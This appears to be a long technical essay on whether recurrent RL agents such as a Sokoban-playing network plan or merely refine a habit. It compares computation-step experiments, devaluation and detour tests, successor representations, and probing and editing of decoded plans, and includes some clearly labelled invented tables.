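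An agent that paces, stepping aside to gain time, makes a first move that isn't towards the goal, which counts as an error in the first-move score. If the score rises after six thinking steps, part of the increase may be because the agent no longer needs to pace. Checking whether the agent returns to its starting square within a few moves without pushing a box would separate pacing from ordinary mistakes.

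### Training with more recurrent steps

A different experiment is to train several policies, each with its own number of computation steps, and compare the results. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) does this on 31 tasks, using a recurrent block that can run any number of times without adding weights. A policy trained with one step has different weights from a policy trained with five and may have learned a different method, so the curve from such an experiment does not show how one policy's preference forms.

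The benefit of extra steps depended strongly on the task. In puzzles with discrete moves, performance often peaked at five steps. In simulated robot tasks, extra steps helped considerably with manipulating objects over long sequences of actions, but only slightly with navigation. On the tasks that gained most, performance rose as much as tenfold between one step and ten.

To test whether depth alone explained this, Ghugare and colleagues compared the ten-step policy with a plain network with a similar number of weights, and with a deep residual network that had about five times as many weights and used at least as much computation. These are some of the final success rates on the training tasks, in per cent. Lights Out is a puzzle in which each press also flips the neighbouring lights.

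| Task | Ten recurrent steps | Deep residual network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the board | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Placing the last two of four boxes | 98.9 | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.5 |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

In the first row, the deep network does almost as well, so the benefit there comes from depth. In Lights Out on the larger board, the deep network fails completely, which suggests that repeating the same operation suits the problem. The benefit of extra steps largely disappeared when Ghugare and colleagues replaced the repeated block with an ordinary residual block, so the block's design matters too. On test tasks with more distant goals than those in training, the recurrent policy did better than the plain network on every task and better than the deep one on most.

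Ghugare and colleagues also prove that, for some tasks, policies limited to less computation can match the best policy on every training task but do arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer tasks. The proof uses specially constructed tasks, so it shows that computation can limit performance, but not that it does so in mazes or box puzzles.

An agent with more computation may also do better because it explores better and collects more useful data. To check this, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second agent on the data that a first one had gathered. Using five computation steps in the second agent gave the biggest improvement, even when the first had used only one. The one-step agent's experience contained most of what the better policy needed, but the one-step network could not use it.

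They also measured where in an episode the extra steps matter. Their method lets a one-step policy choose n moves before the five-step policy takes over again, and calculates the loss:

loss = v₅(s₀) − (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv₅(sₙ)).

Here v₅ is the return expected under the five-step policy, the r's are the rewards collected during the n moves, and γ is the discount for delay. With n = 1, this measures the return lost by making a single move with less computation. On one of the box tasks, this loss peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their places. The Sokoban agent also benefits most from extra time early in a level, so computation matters most for the opening moves in two quite different networks.

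### Letting the network decide when to stop

Each of these policies uses the same number of steps for every decision. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a policy that chooses the number for itself, up to eight. After each step, one head gives the probabilities of the actions and another gives the probability h of stopping now. The chance of stopping at exactly step d is therefore

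q(d) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_{d−1}) h_d, for d < 8,

and the policy always stops at step 8 if it gets that far. Training rewards good outcomes, charges a small price for each step, and adjusts the decision to stop together with the choice of action.

Suppose 20% of positions need five steps and the rest need one. A policy that gives each position the steps it needs uses 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 steps on average and gets every position right. Salla and Stepputtis prove that a policy which uses the same average number of steps, but chooses the number without regard to the position, must fall short of this by at least 0.2 × (1 − 1.8/5) = 0.128 times a constant. The constant measures how much too little processing hurts performance in the hard positions.

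On twelve tasks, the trained policy used 3.3 steps on average. Salla and Stepputtis compared it with the best policy that always used one, two, four or eight steps. It came out ahead on seven tasks, tied on one and fell behind on four. These are eight of the twelve, with each task on its own reward scale:

| Task | Best fixed number of steps | Reward, best fixed | Reward, learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
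| Four-legged robot in a maze | 4 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
| The same, with less varied difficulty | 1 | 0.692 | 0.678 |
| Picking up a cube | 4 | 0.491 | 0.493 |
| Stacking cubes | 4 | 0.451 | 0.458 |
| Stacking cubes, with rare misalignments | 1 | 0.634 | 0.592 |
| Rearranging several objects | 8 | 0.408 | 0.417 |
| Button puzzle | 8 | 0.407 | 0.402 |
| Four-room grid | 8 | 0.973 | 0.951 |

Most of the gains are small, and only three of the seven are statistically significant. The column of best fixed numbers is more useful here because it shows that extra processing stops helping at different points on different tasks. Of the twelve tasks, three did best with one step, three with four, and six with eight, the maximum. One of the three that did best with one step was so easy that every policy got a perfect score.

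The learned policy failed most clearly on the four-room grid, where it did worse than a fixed policy with the same average depth at all twenty training settings that Salla and Stepputtis tried. Ghugare and colleagues found that navigation gains little from extra steps, but here the fixed policy did best with all eight. Knowing that a task involves navigation is evidently not enough to predict whether extra steps will help.

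Action heads at every depth can be used to read a policy's early preferences, but training biases these readings because each head learns mainly from positions in which the policy stopped at its depth. The head at step 1 therefore learns mostly from positions that need little processing, and the head at step 8 may learn from very few positions. A poor readout at step 1 in a hard position may reflect the head's lack of training on such positions. Training all the heads on the same positions would avoid this bias but might encourage the network to form its preference sooner than it otherwise would.

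Salla and Stepputtis tested whether their policy depends on the extra steps by forcing it to stop at step 1 in the quarter of decisions where it normally uses the most steps. On a cube-picking task, reward fell by 0.106, compared with 0.039 when they cut short an equal number of decisions at random. But the targeted cuts also removed more steps than the random ones. When the number of steps removed was matched, the average difference between targeted and random cuts shrank from 0.046 to 0.012 over nine tasks. The number of steps removed therefore explains most of the policy's apparent skill in choosing which decisions get extra steps, though a small difference remained on seven of the twelve tasks.

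They also repeated the test of whether better data explains the gain. On picking up a cube, giving a one-step policy's data to a learner that could set its own depth raised reward only from 0.32 to 0.36, while training the same kind of learner on an adaptive policy's data gave 0.49. However, the learner with the one-step data also learned to stop after one step, so it never used the extra processing. This is compatible with the different result of Ghugare and colleagues, because their second agent had to use all five steps. Researchers should therefore measure a network's depth before assuming that it uses the extra steps available to it.

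### Two processes with the same curve

We would expect a planner to improve with more computation, since a longer search can look further ahead, but a process that never considers a course of action can improve in the same way. For instance, a network could close off every square with only one open neighbour on each tick, except those holding the agent and the goal. In the example maze, the first tick closes the bottom left corner, which has one open neighbour. Up is then the only way out of the start, so the agent goes up.

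Suppose the agent is in a larger maze without loops, at a fork where the wrong branch dead-ends after twelve squares. The closing rule needs twelve ticks to close that branch back to the fork. A planner that looks one move further along each branch on every tick needs about as long to reach the dead end, unless it finds the goal first. Both start with even odds at the fork, settle on the move towards the goal after about twelve ticks, and need more ticks for longer branches, although the planner compares where the branches lead and the closing rule only removes squares from a map.

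A curve that later declines also doesn't distinguish a learned search from a learned closing rule. The DRC agent's slight decline after sixteen thinking steps could come from either, because both may go wrong when the network runs for longer than it did in training. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that their network assigns values to several plans and chooses among them, and found none. They believe, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this way, and they say their other results, including the gains from thinking time, are compatible with both search and refinement by rules of thumb.

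## Telling planning from stepwise refinement

Planning and stepwise refinement can both change the preferred move between computation steps and produce a score that rises with computation, so telling them apart requires more exact definitions. At decision time, a planning network generates possible courses of action, predicts where each leads, and selects a move by comparing those predictions. A refining network corrects its current preference using learned rules, such as "avoid corners" or "follow the corridor that bends towards the goal", and none of these corrections depends on where a course of action would end.

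Researchers use different definitions of planning and search. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Taufeeque and colleagues call any sequence of future actions a plan, and reserve the word "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network that holds a single plan, predicts where it leads and repairs it is therefore planning by Bush and colleagues' definition, but not searching by Taufeeque and colleagues'. Two studies could describe this network differently even if they agreed on every fact about it.

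### Two invented tables

A test could use mazes without loops in which the agent always starts at a fork with two branches. Only one branch leads to the goal, so a random first move is correct 50% of the time. The other branch is longer than any route to a goal, so the agent can't identify the correct branch by reaching the end of the wrong one first.

Let the planner look three squares further along both branches at every computation step. It guesses until it finds the goal, and from then on it takes the right branch 95% of the time. These are its goalward first moves, in per cent:

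| Distance to the goal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 6 | 50 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 95 | 95 |
| 12 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 95 |

A network that refines a first guess might guess better near the goal, where training gives clearer feedback. Each later step might then correct a quarter of the remaining errors at every distance from the goal.

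| Distance to the goal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| 6 | 70 | 78 | 83 | 87 |
| 9 | 60 | 70 | 78 | 83 |
| 12 | 50 | 63 | 72 | 79 |

In the planner's table, each row goes straight from chance to its maximum, and the jump comes one step later for every three additional squares of distance. In the refinement table, all the rows improve from the start.

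The contrast between planning and refinement disappears if the distance bands are too wide. Averaged evenly over distances from 1 to 12, the planner's scores would rise smoothly from 61% to 73%, 84% and 95%, which looks like refinement. A planner that begins with a learned guess would also show signs of both, with rows that start above chance and then jump.

The second table covers only one kind of refinement. The numbers can also rise because the agent becomes more confident, or because information spreads slowly across the board. This slow spread can even reproduce the planner's table exactly.

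### Growing confidence

Confidence is the easier of these to rule out, so it should come first. A network gives each move a score called a logit, then converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. With logits of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the preferred move has a probability of 0.43. Doubling all four logits raises this to 0.61, and quadrupling the original logits raises it to 0.85, but the ranking of the moves stays the same. This change, called sharpening, has the same effect as increasing the rationality parameter β in the predictive measure of goal-directedness.

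Sharpening can look like progress towards the goal. Suppose the goalward move ranks first in 60% of positions and second in the other 40%, and the logits are always those above. The average probability of a goalward move is then 36%. If later steps quadruple the logits, it rises to 56%, although the goalward move still ranks second in the same 40% of positions.

Scoring only the top move is one check, and it would give 60% at every step in this example. But it misses progress when the goalward move rises from fourth place to second. A second check rescales the logits at each step until the average entropy matches the final step's, then compares the goalward probabilities again. Any remaining rise must come from a change in the relative sizes of the logits. It makes sense to report both checks. Sharpening can't explain the improvement of Leela's chess network, because its typical entropy stayed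 roughly constant.

### Information that has to travel

In the DRC agent of Bush and colleagues, local information moves one square per layer, or three squares per tick. Information about a goal 4 squares away reaches the agent's square on the second tick, and information about a goal 12 squares away on the fourth.

Suppose a network has learned only to move towards the side from which the goal's signal arrives. In an empty room, it would find the right first move in fewer computation steps from starts near the goal than from starts far away, just like the planner. But it doesn't predict or compare anything, and the extra steps for far starts come from its wiring.

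The real DRC agent is less restricted than this. Taufeeque and colleagues describe an output head that reads the final state of the whole board, so it can combine the positions of the agent and the goal before any signal has crossed the space between them. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, which provides another shortcut. These shortcuts help less with finding the route, because the network must still work out which gaps connect to each other.

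Empty rooms are a useful control because there is nothing to plan in them. If the first move still settles later when the start is far from the goal, the time information takes to travel probably explains that much of the delay, and only the extra delay in mazes needs another explanation. But a network trained only in mazes may behave oddly in an empty room, so a comparison within mazes helps too. For example, two goals could each be four squares away in a straight line, one down an open corridor and the other behind a wall, twelve moves away by the only route. Signals between neighbouring squares can pass through the wall, so they would arrive from both goals at the same time. A process that follows the open squares would take longer when the goal is behind the wall.

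Another control is a feed-forward network of equal depth, which for the DRC agent means nine layers with the same local reach. If its readouts show the same delay with distance, the delay doesn't depend on running one block repeatedly. This network could still be planning, since Taufeeque and colleagues report evidence of plans that influence behaviour in a feed-forward network.

The remaining control is a network with global connections, in which information can pass between any two squares within one layer. If distant goals still take longer in this network, distance across the board is not the bottleneck, and the number of moves in the route becomes a better explanation. However, a network with different connections may learn a different method, so this control is better evidence about what causes such delays in general than about the original agent.

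### Reversals on detour maps

Neither sharpening nor the travel of information would make a network abandon a move that points straight at the goal. Detour maps test whether a network does abandon it. For example, a corridor might run from the agent towards the goal but end at a wall after six squares, while the real route leaves in the opposite direction. On such maps the direct move, which points at the goal, always differs from the goalward move, which starts the real route, so the tester can track both.

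A planner that examines the obvious route first may favour the direct move at first and then switch to the goalward move. The table compares invented probabilities for such a planner, in per cent, with those of a network that only sharpens. The sharpening network starts with a logit of 1 for the direct move and 0.5 for the goalward move, then multiplies these logits by 2, 3 and 4 in later steps.

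| Step | Planner: direct | Planner: goalward | Sharpening: direct | Sharpening: goalward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 15 | 43 | 26 |
| 2 | 60 | 22 | 61 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 58 | 76 | 17 |
| 4 | 10 | 84 | 85 | 12 |

Over successive computation steps, a planner makes fewer direct moves and more goalward ones. Sharpening instead strengthens the mistaken preference for the direct move, and a network that only relays the direction of the goal would keep favouring the move into the wall. Bush and colleagues decoded a pattern like the planner's inside the DRC agent, which first planned an appealing route for a box and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

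The test needs a matching set of maps in which the end of the corridor is open, so that the direct move is correct. A network that had only learned to avoid long corridors would reverse its first move on both sets.

A reversal still doesn't prove that the network compares consequences, because the rule that closes off dead ends would also turn the agent away from the corridor. To distinguish this rule from planning, the tester can use maps where both branches reach the goal, one in eight moves and the other in fourteen, and the direct move leads into the longer branch. These maps have no dead ends, so the rule wouldn't change the agent's first move, but a planner could still find the shorter route.

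The timing of the reversal gives a further clue. If a longer dead end delays it, the network may be following that corridor to its end. If a longer real route delays it, the network may be working back from the goal or reversing only once it finds a way through.

The absence of a reversal is weaker evidence, because a planner may start with no preference or finish planning within the first step that the tester can read. The Sokoban agent is a good candidate for the test because it tends to be greedy without extra time.

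### Changing the reward and changing the route

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats because they could not read the animals' internal computation step by step. After training a rat, they changed one fact about its world and observed its choice before it could learn from new results.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) used the outcome devaluation test in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them a second food that did not depend on the lever. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever's food in one group and to the second food in a control group. In the test phase, pressing the lever produced no food. Rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats. They could not have learned during this phase that pressing now led to something unpleasant, so they probably combined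 what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

Other tests change the route instead. In a detour task by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, three paths of increasing length lead to food, and the two shorter ones share a final stretch. A block on that stretch closes both, so an animal that has learned the layout should take the longest path without first trying the middle one. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* put 40 simulated animals through this task. They had 12 trials with every path open and 156 with only the shortest one blocked before the block moved to the shared stretch. The simulated animals planned with a learned map of the maze, and their choices matched those of the original rats.

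An agent can pass the devaluation test and fail the detour test if it stores predictions of where it will end up. Researchers call such a store a successor representation. For every pair of states, it holds a number M(s, s′), which is how often the agent expects to be in s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′,

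where R(s′) is the reward in s′. The agent can calculate this in one pass, with no look-ahead at the time of decision.

Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors. The left one runs through rooms A and C to room X, which holds food worth 10. The right one runs through rooms B and D to room Y, which holds food worth 5. With a discount of 0.9 per move, M(A, X) is 0.9², or 0.81. The value of A is therefore 8.1, the value of B is 4.05, and the agent goes left.

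The experimenter then empties X and puts the agent directly into it, so that it learns the food is gone. R(X) falls to zero and so, as a result, does the value of A. The agent therefore goes right on its next trip, which passes the devaluation test.

In the other version, the food stays in X, but the experimenter blocks the way from C to X and puts the agent into C to discover this. The agent updates its predictions by the rule

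M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [1ₛ + γ M(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)],

where s is the state it has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, γ is the discount, α is a learning rate and 1ₛ counts the current visit to s. The rule changes the predictions for C but not for A, which the agent hasn't revisited. The value of A is still 8.1, so the agent goes left and walks up to the block.

| What the agent has stored | Food removed from X | Way from C to X blocked |
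|---|---|---|
| Values of states only | Goes left | Goes left |
| Predictions of future states | Goes right | Goes left |
| Results of single moves, combined at decision time | Goes right | Goes right |

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) ran both tests in simulated grid mazes and found the same pattern. Of the many parameter settings it tried, some made a normally successful method fail, but none made a failing method succeed. Passing is therefore more informative than failing, because it rules out the methods that cannot pass, while an agent with the right method might fail just because it learned poorly.

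People show some signs of the same pattern. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the procedure, in which participants first learn two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the second halves of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening images, which they have not seen since the first stage. Either swap reverses which opening image is the better choice. In two experiments, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, found that people adapted less well to changed transitions (the swapped images) than to changed rewards. Momennejad and colleagues describe the stored predictions as "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

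### Using these tests on networks

In the example maze, the first move towards the goal changes from up to down if the goal moves to the bottom left corner or the wall moves up one square. A network trained with many goal positions but only in this maze could store where each first move leads. It would then go down for the new goal but still go up after the wall moved.

A network trained on many mazes has no single layout to store, and if it sees the whole map, the new wall is part of its input. The test then measures whether a change far along the route affects the first move. If an agent has memory but sees only its surroundings, the experimenter can place it beside the new wall and then return it to the start with its memory intact. A language model can be told in a sentence that a door is now locked. In every case, the agent must make its first move before it receives any feedback.

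Unequal results on the two changes have more than one explanation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compared people with several simulated learners, including one that plans but learns about rewards faster than about transitions, with learning rates of 0.9 and 0.3. After one surprising experience, its estimates have moved 90% of the way to the new reward but only 30% of the way to the new transition. It could therefore plan and still fail the detour test, because its map is out of date. Before testing a network's first move, it is worth checking that the network has registered the change, for example by looking at its move right next to the new wall.

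Repeating the changes during training creates a different problem, because an agent can learn habits that look like planning. In the two-step task, a common experiment with people, each of two actions usually leads to a different second state, and the state that pays better changes from time to time. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* showed that model-free agents can exploit this regularity. For instance, an agent might learn to choose the action that usually leads to the state where it was last rewarded, without ever evaluating actions by looking ahead. A wall that moves between the same two places in training could teach a network a similar habit, so a test should use a kind of change that did not occur in training.

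### Agents whose method is known

Much of this uncertainty comes from comparing a network with an imagined planner or an imagined habit. A better approach is to build some agents whose method is known and run them through the same measurements. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* used this approach to compare the paths of simulated agents with those of rats and people looking for a hidden goal in an open area where the obstructions changed often. Both species most resembled agents with a successor representation, and people's paths also had some features of agents that plan by tree search.

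For maze networks, value iteration should be one of the comparison agents. It gives the goal a value and then updates every other square in repeated sweeps:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of γ Vₖ(s′),

where s′ is the square that action a leads to from s. If the goal has a value of 1 and every other square starts at 0, values spread outwards one move per sweep, along open squares only. In the example maze with γ = 0.97, the square above the usual start is five moves from the goal. It gets its value, 0.97⁵ or about 0.86, on the fifth sweep. Until then the two legal moves are tied, and afterwards the agent goes up.

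When value iteration runs three sweeps per computation step, starts 3, 6, 9 and 12 moves from the goal settle at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. These results match the planner's table, except that they don't include the 5% of slips. If the measurements don't show this pattern for value iteration, something is wrong with the measurements.

The other essential comparison is a reactive network trained to copy the first moves of a shortest-path solver. The network must be restricted, because a deep network trained to copy a planner may learn to plan. One option is to give it only the five-by-five block of squares around the agent and the direction of the goal. It then can't trace a long route, though it may still do well near the goal.

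The table gives the expected results for these and some other agents. The last three start out preferring the direct move, and the new wall is far from the agent.

| Comparison agent | Far goals settle later | Reverses on detour maps | Adapts to a moved goal | Adapts to a new wall | Finds the shorter of two open routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit that sharpens | No | No | No | No | No |
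| Imitation network with a local view | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stored predictions, familiar maze | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closing dead ends | Depends on the dead ends | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value iteration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forward search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Value iteration and forward search get the same results throughout. Adding more branches of the same length could distinguish them if the search examines one branch at a time, because the extra branches would slow the search but not value iteration. A search that follows all branches in parallel would still be indistinguishable from value iteration.

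### Cases in the middle

Whether value iteration counts as planning depends on the definition. It uses knowledge of single moves to work out the long-run consequences of actions, then compares actions by those consequences, and Russek and colleagues treat it as a standard model-based method. But it improves its estimates step by step and never produces an explicit route. It would not qualify as search under the definition Taufeeque and colleagues use, which requires competing plans.

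*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that refines its actions even more literally. It is built on LeWorldModel, the learned model of action effects that Singh tested. The controller drafts five blocks of actions, and the frozen model predicts the resulting states. A correction network receives the draft, the predicted states and their distance from the goal, and adjusts all five blocks together. After three corrections, the agent carries out the first block, observes the result and starts again.

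On held-out examples of a task that involves pushing a block into position, the average predicted distance to the goal at the end of the plan fell from 0.058 to 0.026, 0.017 and 0.015 over the three corrections. The controller uses 20 model predictions per decision. The search method that Bansal and colleagues used for comparison uses 45,000, because it tries 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds and predicts the five blocks of each plan. On the same fifty trials, the controller succeeded in 94% and the search in 34% when both replanned after every block. When both carried out all five blocks of a plan before replanning, the figures were 88% and 90%, too close to tell apart with so few trials.

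The controller plans in the sense of Bush and colleagues, because predicted consequences drive every correction, but it doesn't search in the sense of Taufeeque and colleagues, because it holds only one plan at a time. Improving step by step is therefore compatible with planning. The two hypotheses differ in whether the corrections depend on predicted consequences.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the controller for more corrections than in training. The predicted distance improved through the fifth correction and then worsened, and the plan never stopped changing. A system that certainly uses predictions can therefore get worse with extra steps, as the Sokoban agent does.

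An earlier version of the controller shows why a planner can make a poor first move. Bansal and colleagues trained it to reach the goal by the end of its five blocks, even if the goal was one block away. It succeeded 88% of the time when it carried out the whole plan, but 52% when it replanned after every block, because each replan moved the deadline back and the agent kept putting off its arrival. The problem disappeared when they trained it to arrive as soon as the example in the data did.

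Recurrent networks can also settle into a plan without a separate evaluation step. Such a network could have one group of units for each future moment, with each unit representing the agent being on a particular square at that moment. Units for neighbouring squares at successive moments excite each other, and units for different squares at the same moment inhibit each other. The input fixes the agent's present position and adds activity wherever there will be a reward. The activity is spread over many squares at first, then settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor, that represents a single path. Recurrent networks trained on tasks with changing rewards can learn much the same arrangement.

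Two paths compete while such a network settles, and the shorter one usually wins, so alternatives affect the outcome. But the network never scores the paths and picks the higher-scoring one. It seems fair to call this planning, because the connections encode where each move leads and the reward at the end of a path influences which path the network settles on. Someone who requires an explicit comparison of values would disagree, though both sides could have identical first-move tables.

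Some agents do the computation for planning before they face a decision. The Dyna method replays past or simulated moves between real ones and uses them to update stored values. Russek and colleagues note that with enough replay it can match full planning, but that it falls back to ordinary habit learning if there is too little time for replay or the situation is really new. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates whether people do something similar while they rest. Planning, as used here, happens at the time of decision, so Dyna doesn't count. A test that allows a pause between the change and the choice might not reveal this difference, but testing both with and without the pause would.

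Russek and colleagues also propose a method that rebuilds the successor predictions from single moves just before each choice. It can handle a blocked corridor, but its predictions assume that the agent will keep its old habits after the first move. Suppose room C has two exits and the agent has always taken the left one. If a large reward appears behind the right exit, the rebuilt predictions give that reward almost no weight, and the agent may not go to C at all. A full planner would also consider changing the later move. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people have difficulty with this kind of change too.

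### A difference of kind or of degree

Russek and colleagues call the difference between methods on their tests categorical, and they are right for any single test. An agent that stores only long-run predictions can't adapt to a distant block on the first trial, even with faster learning or a different discount. It has to revisit the rooms in between. Methods differ in kind in what they store and what they combine at decision time, and these differences determine which changes an agent can handle without new experience.

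Intermediate cases make it hard to draw a single line between planners and other agents. An agent that uses stored predictions can adapt to a moved reward but not to a blocked route. An agent that rebuilds its predictions when it makes a decision can adapt to both, but not to every change that requires new habits later on. Dyna moves between habit and planning depending on how much replay it gets. A single agent can also change over time. *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* describes a simulated agent that looks further ahead when it is uncertain and less far as it becomes confident. With the same learned model, an agent may plan ten moves ahead in one position and hardly at all in another.

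Both views can be right because they answer different questions. For a given change, a first move either depends on combining facts about separate parts of the route or it doesn't, but how far ahead this works, and in what share of positions, is a matter of degree. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* makes the related point that failures on these tests can reveal an agent's shortcuts, such as reusing quantities it learned earlier.

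Reporting which changes a network adapts to, and at what distance, is more useful than calling it a planner. The tester can place a new wall at different points along the route and record the farthest one for which the network still corrects its first move. If the network responds to a wall four moves away but not to one twelve moves away, this is evidence that it looks ahead at least four moves. The tester can then predict that in new mazes the network will avoid short dead ends and walk into long ones.

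## Decoding an agent's plans and altering them

Behavioural tests can't distinguish value iteration from forward search, and an agent with a sufficiently general habit may pass any one of them. With access to a network's activations, researchers can look for the plan directly. Bush and colleagues did this for the Sokoban-playing DRC agent. They trained probes to read the agent's future moves from its memory, watched the decoded plan change from tick to tick, and then altered the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

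### Reading a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the 32 numbers each layer of the DRC agent stores for a square would encode two things. One is whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction. The other is whether it will push a box off the square, and in which direction. The possible labels for each are up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded whole episodes (3,000 for training the probes and 1,000 for testing them) before labelling the squares.

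The probe gives each answer k a score,

l_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers for the square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. A probe has only 160 weights and sees one square at a time, so it has little room to solve the puzzle itself.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so plain accuracy is misleading. If 90% of squares had this answer, a probe that always gave it would be right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for the five answers with equal weight. The F1 score for an answer combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the fraction of that answer's true cases it finds. In the 90% example, the probe that always answers "never" would get a macro F1 score of 0.19 out of 1.

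The baseline was the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation instead of the network's memory. Probes trained on the memory did far better. Giving a probe the surrounding three-by-three block of squares improved the baseline a lot but hardly helped the memory probes, so the network seems to store information about each square at the matching position in its memory.

The baseline matters because an agent's future can be easy to predict even if the agent represents none of it. The habitual agent in the example maze always takes the same six moves, and a probe could learn its route from the map alone. Beating the baseline shows that the network has computed something about its own future, but not that it uses this information to choose a move. A forecast of its coming moves would help the DRC agent estimate its return even if it chose every move by habit.

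### Watching the plan form

Bush and colleagues pictured the plan after each tick by drawing the predicted directions on the board as arrows. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they met. In one level, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target. One of these boxes could reach only that target. On the fourth and fifth ticks, the arrows for the other box turned towards a different target.

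The arrows also formed sensible routes on boards unlike those in training, including boards with five or six boxes and boards with no agent. On some of the boards without an agent, the plan appeared and then faded. When the researchers opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the plan sometimes switched to it and sometimes stayed the same. They built most of these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often these behaviors occur.

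In a more systematic test over 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or fifteen extra ticks, and scored the decoded plan after each tick. The macro F1 rose over the fifteen ticks in all three layers.

This score compares the plan with what the agent later did, not with the best solution, so a bad plan scores well if the agent carries it out. The rise therefore shows that the plan gets closer to the agent's eventual behaviour, which would also happen under stepwise refinement.

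### Corridors of different lengths

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues varied distance and computation together. Each level has a corridor with one entrance, and a box and its target lie at the far end. A second target is on the entrance square, with a second box beside it, and the agent starts next to this second box. Pushing it onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box. The agent has to push the near box out of the way instead.

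The researchers used 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and gave the agent up to five thinking steps. The table shows how many it needed to solve at least half the levels of each length. (One sentence of the paper gives the second length as 4, but the lengths tested were 2, 6, 10 and 14.)

| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first real move |
|---|---|---|
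| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

This comes close to a table of first moves by distance and computation step. It counts only solved levels, so an agent that starts correctly but fails later gets no credit for that level. But the greedy push by itself makes a level unsolvable, so the agent must have avoided it in every level it solved.

If thinking steps helped only by filling an empty memory, the number needed would not obviously depend on the corridor. A more serious rival explanation is the time information takes to travel. However, signals between neighbouring squares can cover nine squares in one thinking step, while the table implies a rate of about four. On a board eight squares wide, a corridor of fourteen squares must also bend, so its far end is closer in a straight line than along the path. The number of steps needed therefore probably depends on a process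 that is slower than signal travel and tied to the corridor's shape.

In levels with the longest corridor, the arrows decoded on the third tick led the agent straight into the near box, pushing it onto the entrance target. Over the following ticks, a path grew back from the box at the far end. When it reached the entrance, the first arrow changed and the agent pushed the near box aside. This suggests that the network works backwards from the distant box. It doesn't show that the network compares complete plans, because value iteration would spread values back along the corridor in much the same way.

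### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues wrote into the network's memory. The weights w_k that recognise an answer also give a direction in which to push the 32 numbers. Adding them to a square's numbers,

g′ = g + w_k,

makes the memory look more as if the answer for that square were k.

The researchers built one set of levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it takes the short path. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short path at every step, and wrote a direction on the first square of the long path until the agent stepped there. A second set of levels offered a short and a long route for pushing a box, and they altered the box predictions in the same way. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison,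 they repeated the test with the weights of untrained random probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Layer altered | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes clearly did better than the random ones, especially in the third layer. Results for the agent's path with random probes had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points over five probes, so some random changes steered the agent well and others hardly at all. Each set's 200 levels were 25 designs in eight orientations, so they provide narrower evidence than 200 different designs would.

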